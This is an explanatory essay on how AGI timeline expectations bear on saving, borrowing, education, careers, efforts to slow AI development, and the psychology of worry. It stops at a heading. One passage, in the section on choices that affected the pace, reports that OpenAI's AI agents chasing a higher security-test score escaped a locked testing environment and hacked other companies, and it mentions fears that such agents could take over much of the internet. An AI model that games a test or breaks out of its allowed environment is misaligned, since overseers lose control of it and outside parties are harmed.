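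The extra saving gains households nothing relative to one another, because they all save equally and end up with equal shares. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less. Saving rates are so high partly because each household gives up some spending today to compete for a larger share of income in every later year. Maresca calls the rates "admittedly extreme" and expects borrowing limits and differences in belief to moderate them.

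The same idea fits into the two-period example. Suppose that if AI transforms the economy, a person with 1% more savings can spend λ% more. The best share to save becomes

*s* = *m* / (1 + *m*), where *m* = *q* + (1 − *q*)λ.

When *q* is one half, the person should save 33% if λ is 0, 50% if it is 1, and 60% if it is 2. If AI kills everyone in half of the cases where it transforms the economy, the 60% falls to 50%. Belief in near-term AGI can therefore raise or lower saving, depending on how likely people are to survive and how much their wealth would matter afterwards.

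Ordinary savers may not be able to buy the assets that matter most. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote to an economist's specification, gives an example in which AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves typical households' share, so their spending falls by a quarter. Shares in listed AI companies would partly offset the loss, but founders and early investors hold stakes that the public can't buy, and some of the companies that will profit may not exist yet. Maresca also points out that a high λ would mostly intensify competition among the very rich. A few thousand dollars of extra savings might then barely raise an ordinary household's share, though it could still pay for food and rent if the household lost its wages.

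### Debt and access to savings

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value if people build AGI reasonably soon, but his *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* still recommends saving most of what one would otherwise have saved. Money would be useful in a normal future and in several unusual ones, including those in which people need it to influence events. If the end looked close, an American could empty a retirement account in about a week and would owe income tax and a 10% penalty.

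Mowshowitz argues that it doesn't take many years for a retirement account's tax advantages to outweigh the penalty for early withdrawal, but the number depends on the saver's tax rates. Someone who pays 25% income tax, earns a 7% annual return, and would otherwise pay 15% tax on each year's gains would need about 15 years to do better than with an ordinary investment. If they emptied the account after three years, they would be 11% worse off. A person who expects to need the money soon therefore has a reason to keep some of it outside such accounts, unless their employer adds enough to cover the penalty.

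Borrowing money in the hope of never repaying it is much riskier. Mowshowitz advises against debt other than a mortgage, because someone who borrows until 2033 has to be able to repay if 2033 turns out to be an ordinary year. For example, a person with the same income in two periods who borrows at 6% interest for seven years would repay about 1.5 units for each unit borrowed. On the same assumption about well-being, they gain from borrowing only if the chance of having to repay is below two thirds. At 50%, the best loan is only 11% of one period's income, because a larger one would leave them too poor if they had to repay it.

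Mowshowitz also warns against giving up other parts of a normal future. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. It also worries the people who love you and makes it harder to admit a mistake, because you would then have to face the damage. He recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks their view was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, but the war never came and they reached retirement without those contributions.

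### Planning for the worlds where AI changes least

One researcher who works on detecting dangerous pathogens expects AI to cause serious changes within two to five years, and plans for them at work. At home, the researcher saves for retirement, accepts bookings to play at dances a year ahead, and is raising children to live in a world something like that of the recent past. The argument for this apparent inconsistency is that very powerful AI will probably make everyone rich or dead whatever they did privately, so personal choices matter most if AI turns out to be only about as important as the internet.

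The argument is strongest for choices that matter only in that ordinary world. Someone choosing between two pension funds should pick the one that would do better there, even if they give that world only a 10% chance, because the choice makes no difference otherwise. But the probability does matter when they choose between a holiday now and a larger pension later, because they would enjoy the holiday in either case. People who think an ordinary future is unlikely may therefore have reason to save less, but they should still choose how to invest their savings with that future in mind.

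There may also be a long period in which AI takes people's jobs but nobody shares the gains. A young Indian doctor described preparing for this in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a forum discussion from around 2022. The doctor thought AGI would probably not arrive slowly, but planned for a slow arrival because they expected a fast one to either fix everything or kill everyone. The plan was to save, emigrate to a country rich enough to support people without work, and avoid specialist training that would take more than ten years. Preparation matters in this scenario because AI changes a great deal, so planning for an ordinary future would not be enough.

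### Long degrees and short courses

The value of a degree depends on how many years of higher pay will follow it. Suppose a four-year degree raises pay by 50% for the remaining 36 years of a career, and the student could otherwise start work at once. Ignoring fees, the degree pays for itself after eight years of work. Suppose also that each year there is a fixed chance that AI makes everyone's pay irrelevant, if it hasn't already. The degree is then worth taking if that chance is below about 9%. At 9%, ordinary pay has an even chance of lasting seven years.

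If fees are half a year's pay for each year of study, the limit on the hazard rate falls to about 6%, or an even chance of lasting ten years. A one-year course that raises pay by 20% is worthwhile, ignoring fees, up to a hazard rate of about 17%. A student who expects AGI soon should therefore prefer a series of qualifications that each raise pay over one long course that raises it only at the end.

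These limits concern pay becoming irrelevant, which could happen years after AGI arrives. They also assume that the student could find a job straight away. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI was eliminating both entry-level jobs and the internships that used to lead to them. A student who can't find work gives up less pay by studying. But jobs could be just as scarce when they graduate, and AI might eliminate the extra pay for graduates long before it eliminates pay in general.

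People's estimates of these risks vary widely. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the Anthropic employees who responded expect AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while 5% of American workers expect the same for their own jobs. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also do work that AI is unusually good at, and their employer sells the technology. A student starting a four-year degree now would graduate around 2030.

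It is even harder to say which subject to study. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that of the American students who had changed subject because of AI, 26% moved to social sciences, 17% to business and 13% to technology. These students didn't agree on which subjects were safe. In April, Fortune (2026) described students looking for "AI-proof" subjects and noted that the advisers they would usually ask are part of the difficulty.

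Mowshowitz noted that earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear had all looked wrong, and advised people to stay flexible and not to abandon their jobs yet. He also thought that, at the margin, learning to code was better than learning something else. That advice now looks weaker, since Greenblatt reported in April 2026 that AI could complete some software projects that would take a person months. The doctor's choices also depended on a forecast about AI. They avoided radiology and surgery, expecting machines to improve quickly at both, and preferred fields such as psychiatry, where patients value human contact. Such reasons are worth considering, but they matter less to a student who can easily change course.

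### A career plan from 2023

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, decided to plan as if he had four years before AGI was close enough for him to do substantially different work, and three more before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. He deliberately made the four-year period shorter than his median estimate for it.

He compared the next year to the first year of a university degree. Each month was about 2% of the whole, so it was worth using well, but he still had time to learn. He planned to put about 70% of his effort into his current research and 20% into learning things with no immediate use. Once AGI was close, he expected to stop exploring new techniques and focus on applying existing ones, perhaps by joining an AI company. He also thought that feeling rushed the year before had probably made him less productive.

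His four years end in 2027, when Lifland and colleagues now expect automated AI research, so the plan has held up well so far. A student who started a four-year degree in 2023 would also finish in 2027. One good guess is little evidence about whether others should use the same dates, but the plan's structure would have helped even if the guess had been wrong, because he left time for slower projects and specified what change in circumstances would call for different work. If AGI had looked no closer by 2027, he could have carried on.

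### What people say they have changed

In the discussion that the doctor joined, one person had reduced their retirement contributions because they couldn't touch the money for almost four decades, and put more into investments they could use sooner. Another, who had once accepted a much lower quality of life to retire early, now spent more. Someone was moving from particle physics to AI safety. But another participant still planned to save and retire early, because a nest egg made them feel less anxious. The participants read a forum about AI risk and chose to answer, so their replies show the kinds of changes people make but not how common those changes are.

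*Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) asked readers of the same forum about their own plans on 18 November 2026, about a week after the large revision in AI forecasts. The two earliest replies argued for keeping one's savings. One said that even a person who expects an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them. Such a person does need a plan, but on the simplest version of the formula they should save only a third as much as someone who is certain to need the money.

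Larger surveys mostly cover AI and jobs, and seldom AGI. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports on 3,801 American students surveyed in October 2025. Because of AI, 42% of bachelor's degree students and 56% of students on shorter associate degrees had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their subject. Across both groups, 16% said they had already changed. The students had volunteered for an online panel, so they may not be typical.

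A 2026 survey of American workers and learners by JFF, a nonprofit that works on employment, found that 11% were changing career because of AI, up from 7% in 2024, and another 12% planned to. Of those aged 16–34, 44% had considered a change, compared with 4% of those aged 55 and over. Someone leaving a job that AI already threatens may have no view about AGI, so neither survey shows how people respond to AGI timelines.

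The best evidence on saving comes from a nationally representative survey of American household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) compares workers who feared losing their jobs to AI with those who didn't. The worried workers were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the next year, after adjustment for income, age and other differences. This runs against economic theory, which suggests that people who expect to lose income will save more while they can.

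These workers may have had less money to spare. In 2025, 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. The survey also counted investing separately from saving, so someone who planned to move money from a bank account into shares could appear to be saving less. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people are following Musk's advice.

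### People who cannot hedge

Advice about how much to save assumes that people have something to save. Gallup (2026) found in April that 39% of Americans had no money in a retirement savings plan, either alone or with a spouse. According to Federal Reserve figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, 55% of American adults had enough savings to cover three months of expenses, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings. Many people with little or no savings would benefit a lot from a small reserve if they lost their jobs to AI, but to build one they would have to cut back on things they need today.

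Young people may also lose the chance to save later. *Why Gen Z's wealth-building future could be threatened by AI* (Cameron, 2026) reports a survey in which 51% of Gen Z respondents called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans, compared with 40% of all respondents. If someone expects AI to end their career before they have built any wealth, the formula may imply that they should save more just when they earn least.

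For these households, protection would have to come mostly from public policy, such as unemployment insurance or a share of the income from AI. Chen argues that explosive growth would make even very wasteful transfers affordable, because there would be much more to distribute. That would help only if a government was willing to make the transfers, and people who lost their wages before the growth arrived would still need support until then.

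## Whether anyone can influence when AGI arrives

Many people assume that they can only adapt to AGI, by saving, retraining or changing career, because nobody can control when it arrives. In *Singularity & Serenity*, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (2025) described AI progress as the work of "a million independent agents chasing irresistible incentives". He thought nobody was in charge of it or could pause it, and asked what good it does to fret about a future you don't control. He quoted the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who separated what is in our control, such as our opinions, desires and actions, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputations.

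The argument is that competition between companies and between states determines when AGI arrives, that no single person can change the result of that competition, and that people should not base their actions on something they can't change.

The last step is false as stated. A farmer can't change the date of the first frost but should still harvest before it. Similarly, the choice between a quick plan and a slow one depends on when AGI will arrive, even for someone who can't influence the date. Epictetus also counted the body among the things outside our control, but people who agree with him still see a doctor because their actions affect their health without fully determining it. Heinemeier Hansson mainly wanted people to stop fretting, which they can do while planning around the date.

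### The date, the outcome and personal exposure

Someone who can't change when AGI arrives may still be able to change how well it turns out, or how badly a given outcome would hurt them. For example, a family with six months' savings will cope better if it loses its wages to AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that people have a lot of influence over the outcome of AI development, and rejects the idea that it carries a fixed chance of disaster. He says that whether people lose control of an AI system depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careless developers could make the risks much worse, but complains that Amodei asserts,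 without much argument, that careful developers can make them very small.

Amodei gives an example of how people with no special power can have influence. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Amodei is also describing his own company's success. But if he is right, a handful of job applicants can change how several companies behave without affecting when AGI arrives.

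The control argument therefore establishes, at most, that one person has little influence over the date.

### What a small influence amounts to

Suppose a thousand people campaign to slow AI development and together raise the chance of a six-month delay by one percentage point. That adds 1.8 days of expected delay, or about 2.6 minutes per campaigner. But the delay applies to everyone alive, and 2.6 minutes for each of 8 billion people comes to about 40,000 person-years.

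The average is a reasonable estimate of what each campaigner's effort is worth, even though campaigns usually have to reach a threshold to succeed. If a law passes once 900 people support it, the last hundred campaigners make no difference. But nobody knows the threshold in advance, so each campaigner has some chance of being the one whose support gets the law passed. The assumption that the campaign would raise the chance of a delay by a percentage point is much more doubtful. If it raised the chance by only a hundredth of a point, each person's share would fall to 400 person-years. A campaign that provoked a backlash could bring AGI closer.

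Some people also have far more influence than others. A thousand employees of leading AI companies could probably do more to affect when AGI arrives than a thousand people chosen at random. Jurkovic wants such employees to help outside groups measure AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide their computing power, to lay the groundwork for a pause.

### Whether a delay would be good

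Forty thousand person-years of delay could be good or bad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. If people had to choose between launching it now and never launching it, launching would raise life expectancy whenever

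(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People could also launch AGI later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Under most of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years, and often much less. The best delay is short if safety research progresses very fast, because a short wait is enough, and also if it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The old and the ill should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

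Bostrom distinguishes the time until AGI becomes possible from any pause between then and its launch. He agrees with Heinemeier Hansson that the first period may be hard to change much, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. But he thinks company leaders or policymakers could deliberately choose to pause. A pause at that stage could also do more good per month than an earlier delay, because researchers could study the real system instead of its predecessors. He expects safety progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause. He advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

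Bostrom's timing models probably overstate the harm of a short wait. He gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But the 170,000 people who die each day add up to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The chance of success then rises from 80% to 82% in the first year, a relative improvement of 2.5%, which only just offsets a 2.5% death rate. At a death rate of 0.8%, it would be worth waiting about ten years, until the risk had fallen to 7%. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today would become more likely to die as they aged. This calculation ignores Bostrom's adjustments for impatience and quality of life.

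In the campaigners' example, the delay could either save or lose lives overall. If AGI would otherwise end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a six-month delay would lead to about 31 million deaths, or about 310 per campaigner. If the delay also reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save about 820 lives per campaigner on average. A reduction of a tenth of a point would save only 82. The delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because new treatments would take time to reach people and some AGI launches would fail.

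These figures count only people alive today, as Bostrom's paper does by design. In a preface to the online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, and that an overall judgement about timing would need to weigh other important factors. Counting years of life also leaves out people's wish for their children to live and for humanity to outlast them. If future generations matter too, reducing the risk of extinction becomes far more important than speed. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's support for moving fast abhorrent in present circumstances.

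Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how long it needs to be. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and would probably require an international agreement because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, a delay of a few months would do little by itself, but it might give governments time to negotiate a longer one.

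### Choices that have affected the pace

Heinemeier Hansson wrote in March 2025 that AI had no pause button. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a security test, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

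A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the letter, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

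Amodei thought that point had come by September. In 2023 he had seen little sense in calls for a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later AI systems from the weak ones they had then. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and partly because of the July hacking incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

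Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace.

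In November Amodei outlined a law that would also require risk assessments and independent testing. Its most direct limit on speed was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. It had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and would postpone the work further if necessary. Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

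#### Whether companies need the government's help

In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as pleading for strict limits on the same day. By then, Sacks had more harshly called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*).

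Anthropic's postponement shows that Sacks is right about permission. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's earlier argument that pausing alone would only "change who the front-runner is". This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Suppose two companies each get 3 units of benefit if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and its rival gets 4. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both race than if they both slow down. If racing carried a penalty of 3 units, each would do better by slowing down.

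The companies could try to agree on a limit among themselves, but Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A law could solve this problem and still favour the companies that helped write it, so Sacks's suspicion is more a reason to examine the law's details than to have no law.

#### Chip controls and Chinese developers

Governments can also slow companies that don't want to slow down. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Many Chinese developers had relied on such data centres abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule as part of a wider crackdown by the government and American AI companies on methods that Chinese developers had long used.

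One of those developers, Moonshot, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case prediction by the company, made within days of the rule taking effect, so it is not yet evidence of a delay.

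If an American company is going to build the first AGI, slowing Moonshot would not directly delay it. It could delay it indirectly, by giving American companies a longer lead and so more time to be careful. Amodei makes this argument for export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But a longer lead improves safety only if the leading companies use it to slow down.

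### How much time the measures would buy

AI development has slowed very little so far. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June lasted less than three weeks and affected who could use them more than how fast the company could develop new ones. New federal laws have mostly stalled, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

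A six-week pause in pretraining matters a great deal to an AI company because, as Amodei points out in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's modelling suggests the pause delays dangerous AI by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

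Waiting periods could have a larger effect. Lifland estimated how they would affect the arrival of automated AI research and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Status | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
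|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic will try it voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | Amodei proposes it for a future law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The estimates assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. Lifland's figures for 60–90 days also assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the estimates are uncertain, and their agreement adds little support because they come from the same model.

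The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the newest model would double the speed of research and the previous one multiplies it by 1.8, researchers using the previous model need 33 days to make the progress they would have made in 30 days with the newest. These small losses add up, so the later milestones in the table slip by more than the waiting period.

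Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day version to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks the best course is to pause that research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

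AI progress is meanwhile speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. At that rate, a company makes a year's worth of its former progress in six months, and the six months it gains are longer than any delay in the table. A measure would have to halve the new pace just to restore the old one. The estimate doesn't prove that calls to slow down have failed, because it is for October, too soon for Amodei's September essay to have had much effect.

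Even with these figures, individuals could have some influence. Suppose the 1,200 people who signed the July letter raised the chance of a 60-day rule by ten percentage points (again an invented number). If the rule would delay superintelligence by 126 days, each signatory would have added about 15 minutes of expected delay, nearly six times as much as each campaigner in the earlier example.

### Whether forecasts speed up the race

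People who forecast AGI may affect when it arrives. An investor who expects it soon has a reason to put more money into AI companies, which can then buy more chips and hire more researchers. A government that expects a rival to build it first has a reason to spend more and regulate less. If enough people respond like this, forecasts of early AGI could help bring it about early.

The available evidence concerns competition more than forecasts. Amodei admits that when a company is ahead, it "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. Both describe the effect of building AI, and a company could have that effect without publishing a forecast. It is hard to learn much from comparing forecasts with investment, because progress in AI affects both. A better test would be whether investment changed after forecasters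 moved their dates for some other reason, such as correcting a mistake in a model.

Forecasts of early AGI can also encourage people to slow down. In September, Amodei gave the speed-up in AI research as his first reason for slowing the pace, and Jurkovic cited METR's report in calling for a pause within a year. The effect probably depends on the audience. A forecast of AGI in 2027 might attract an investor and alarm a legislator, and nobody has measured which response has changed the pace more.

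This also makes forecasters harder to judge afterwards. If the November warning from Lifland and colleagues helped bring about a long pause, automated AI research might not arrive in 2027, but their forecast could still have been right, because it assumed no such slowdown.

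## Whether worrying about timelines does any good

Even if people can influence when AGI arrives or how well it goes, they can plan and act without feeling anxious, so Heinemeier Hansson's question about what good it does to fret still needs an answer. Worry is useful if it gets people to do something worthwhile that they would otherwise neglect, or if it makes a bad outcome easier to bear. But anxious people may also sleep badly, make hasty decisions or wear themselves out.

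### What worry can do

In *The surprising upsides of worry*, the psychologists Sweeny and Dooley (2017) describe two benefits of worrying. It can motivate people by keeping a danger in mind until they deal with it. It can also soften bad news. Someone who has braced themselves to fail an exam will be less shocked if they fail and more pleased if they pass.

The first benefit depends on control. According to AB magazine's *When worrying can be positive*, Sweeny and Dooley concluded that worry shows people the importance of acting when they have control over an outcome. For example, people who worry about losing their wages to AI can build up some savings. But if they worry about which month a company will finish training AGI, they can rarely change the month, although they may still need to change their own plans.

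The second benefit is greatest when people know roughly when the news will come. A student can brace for an exam result in the week before it arrives. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so someone who wanted to be ready for bad news about it might have to stay anxious for decades.

Worry also seems to work best when it is about a specific danger. *When We Should Worry More* describes an experiment in which people watched a video about melanoma and then chose what to buy in a game about lost luggage. Those whom the video worried more spent a larger share of their money on sun protection (a correlation of 0.42). People who were more anxious in general did not make safer choices, and those who worried more in general had weaker intentions to protect themselves.

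Worry about AGI may lead to less useful action than the same amount of worry about sun damage. Sunscreen is cheap, effective and easy to buy, but a person worried about AGI has no equivalent.

### Climate anxiety and action

There is much more evidence on climate change, which, like AGI, is something one person acting alone can do little about. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 60 results from 20 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between anxiety about the environment and action to protect it. If both follow a bell curve, someone with above-average anxiety has about a 58% chance of doing more than average. The paper gives a total of 34,206 participants, but its reported sample sizes suggest that it counted many people more than once.

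The correlation varied so much between studies that in a new one it could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some settings more anxious people may do less. The average was 0.36 for collective action, such as activism, and 0.22 for private action, such as saving energy at home, although the gap narrowed in studies that adjusted for other differences between people. If the pattern holds for AI, worry is more likely to go with campaigning than with private precautions.

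However, 88% of the results came from surveys that measured anxiety and action at the same time. Anxiety may lead to activism, but activists also hear more alarming news, and caring a lot about the climate may make people both anxious and active. The questionnaires can also inflate the correlation by counting engagement as a form of anxiety. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* examined the parts of one anxiety scale separately and found that the part about behavioural engagement best predicted what American students did. The parts that measured distress had weaker links to action.

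The best test of cause and effect is a Massey University doctoral thesis, *Do climate anxiety and pro-environmental behaviour affect one another?* It surveyed 700 Australian and New Zealand adults five times, a month apart, and compared each person's anxiety and behaviour with their own usual levels. People who had been more anxious than usual did no more than usual for the environment the following month. Doing more than usual didn't make them less anxious a month later either. Few participants were very anxious, though, and monthly surveys could miss effects that lasted only a few days.

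Very strong anxiety may get in the way of action. *When climate anxiety motivates versus paralyzes* (2026) found, in a survey of 1,205 Dutch people, that those with moderate climate anxiety reported more environmental action than those with low or high anxiety. High anxiety may overwhelm people, but seeing no way to help may also make people more anxious, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

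### What worry costs

The largest review of climate anxiety, covering 94 studies and 170,000 people in 27 countries, found that more anxious people took more action but had lower wellbeing (Dunne, 2025, *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*). The review's lead author, the psychologist Clara Kühner, considers climate anxiety a normal, healthy reaction to a real threat, but says people need mental-health support if it disturbs their sleep or daily life.

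*A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) combined 25 studies and found a correlation of about −0.30 between the two. The causation could run either way, since people who already feel low may find more to be anxious about. *Climate anxiety and its association with health behaviours* (Williams et al., 2024) followed people closely over time and concluded that making someone anxious about the climate might not always affect their health or wellbeing much.

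#### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is in some ways a closer comparison, because it could kill people suddenly and most of them could do little to prevent it. Surveys in the 1980s found that fear of war was common among adolescents, especially girls. Several surveys linked the fear to distress, but one author argued that worrying about nuclear war went with good mental health.

None of those studies followed the same adolescents over time. For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) followed 626 Finnish school students, whom they first questioned just before the Gulf War of 1991. In 1995 the participants answered a standard questionnaire about strain, low mood, lost sleep and similar problems. Of those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week, 42% scored high enough to suggest a common mental disorder, compared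 with 24% of those who had not feared it at all. After the researchers adjusted for general anxiety and other differences, weekly fear was still associated with about twice the odds of such a score. Less frequent fear made no clear difference.

Poikolainen and colleagues left out students who had already used mental-health services. Even so, the fear may have been an early sign of vulnerability rather than a cause of later problems. The researchers also didn't ask whether the fearful students had done anything useful about nuclear war.

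After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found that nearly a quarter of the Czech students surveyed had started to prepare for a nuclear accident, for example by storing food or looking for the nearest shelter. Students who were more afraid of nuclear war also had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A week's supply of food is useful in many emergencies, but continuing to worry after buying it doesn't make it more useful.

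#### Anxiety about AI

Research on AI anxiety has mostly measured fears other than AGI arriving soon. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025. Those with more AI anxiety had more symptoms of depression (correlation 0.32) and of general anxiety (0.34). But many of the scale's 21 questions are about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it or finding humanlike robots frightening. One is about AI getting out of control, and none is about human extinction or when AGI will arrive. Average scores were among the highest in retired people, so the scale measures more than fear for one's own job.

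A psychiatric review from August 2026, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, treats existential fear as a separate category. It describes this fear as distress about a threat that is hard to predict, influence or control, and suggests that imagined scenarios, media coverage and experts' warnings can strengthen it. People who follow AI forecasts closely see all three often. But researchers have yet to test whether worry about AGI timelines leads people to do anything useful, so the studies of climate worry remain the best guide. They suggest that worry and action are often correlated, but give little reason to think that more worry would produce more action.

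### The debate over "You will be OK"

In *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (December 2025), the student Parv Mahajan described living with short timelines. Over one semester, Anthropic's AI, Claude, had gone from not understanding his homework to solving it easily. He had stopped attending lectures and spent most of his time in the research building. He thought his effect on the risk would almost certainly be negligible, but that if he didn't try now, he would never have the chance. He grieved for a world that might end, but also felt lucky to be alive at such an important time.

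Many young readers recognised the feeling. One 15-year-old wondered whether to prepare for exams that might not matter in five years.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI alignment at OpenAI, replied with *You will be OK*. He thinks governments and companies should worry about a catastrophe even if it is unlikely. But he argues that an individual who faces a probability *X* of a disaster beyond their control should concentrate on the remaining 1 − *X*. Americans and Russians did this during the Cold War, going about their lives despite the threat of nuclear war. For dangers people can partly control, such as road accidents, he recommends taking sensible precautions, like wearing a seat belt, and then putting the danger out of mind.

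Critics objected first to the title, because it predicts what will happen while most of the post is about how to live. On 1 January 2026 Barak added a note separating the two. He predicted that AI would most likely make nearly everyone's life much better, and he advised readers to live day to day as though things would be fine, whether or not they shared that prediction. He conceded that a more accurate title would have said that he *believed* readers would *most likely* be OK.

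#### Risks below 50%

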